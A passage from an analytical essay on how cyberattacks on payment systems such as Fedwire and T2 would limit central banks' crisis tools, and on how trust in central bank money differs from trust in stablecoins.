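The damage stayed small partly because the largest American banks did not use this provider. Ten banks send 60% of Fedwire payments. If their payments had fallen by 46%, the direct disruption would have been about 28% of the total instead of 0.32%. According to Finextra, researchers at the New York Fed simulated an attack on one of the five largest banks and estimated that it would affect more than a third of the network's assets. If other banks held on to their cash out of uncertainty, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times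 daily GDP. Kotidis and Schreft object that such simulations depend on assumptions about how banks react and leave out their emergency plans. The real attack supports their objection, since those plans cut the damage by more than half, but it was much smaller than the simulated one.

More importantly, Fedwire kept working, and all three of the Federal Reserve's measures depended on that. If attackers disabled T2, the ECB could still approve a loan, but the bank would receive the money as a balance in a system it couldn't use. Extra hours would not help until the system was running again. Banks faced part of this problem in the February 2025 outage, when they struggled to pledge collateral. Pontes would not get around this problem either, because its payments also become final in T2.

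An attack that corrupts records would be even harder to handle. A central bank is supposed to lend only to solvent banks, but it cannot quickly establish whether a bank is solvent if the bank's accounts are unreliable. It would have to choose between lending on a guess and risking that a solvent bank misses its payments. Good collateral makes lending less risky, provided the collateral records are intact.

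Some central bank money, such as banknotes, doesn't depend on T2. The bakery could still buy flour with them, at least until it and its customers ran out. But banks can't settle hundreds of thousands of large payments a day in cash. The guarantee of settlement is therefore only as dependable as the systems that carry it out, and a central bank can't repair those systems by creating more money.

### Whether trust in central banks is also contingent

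Escrivá contrasted the "contingent confidence" behind stablecoins with the trust that central banks provide. But he also said Latin America's central banks had gained their credibility over two decades. Credibility they had to earn can be lost, so trust in them is also contingent.

From 1991, Argentina promised to exchange one peso for one US dollar and held dollar reserves to back the promise, much as a stablecoin issuer does. The promise collapsed in early 2002 after a run on the banks. Having a public institution as the issuer made little difference, because Argentina could create pesos but not dollars.

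Escrivá praised the region's flexible exchange rates for absorbing shocks. A central bank with a flexible rate also has no promised exchange rate for people to test by withdrawing reserves. The ECB can always honour its promise that a euro is a euro, but it sometimes fails to keep inflation at the promised 2% over the medium term. When euro-area inflation reached 10.6% in October 2022, people complained but did not abandon the euro.

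Stablecoins and central bank money therefore fail in different ways. A run on a stablecoin drains its reserves, but when someone loses faith in the euro and sells it, the euros pass to another person and no reserve shrinks. The exchange rate may fall and prices may rise, and if enough people lose faith, the selling can feed on itself, as it has in hyperinflations. But the central bank can respond by raising interest rates, and people still need euros to pay taxes and debts. A stablecoin issuer whose assets fall short can't do anything comparable and needs money from someone else.

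This difference gives central banks an advantage as anchors, but only where people trust them to control inflation. Where people don't, a dollar token from a well-run private issuer can be the better choice, as many savers in Latin America have evidently decided. Escrivá's claim that no private instrument can substitute for a central bank is therefore too broad, although the best-known private issuers still rely on a better-run central bank, because they promise to redeem their tokens in its money.
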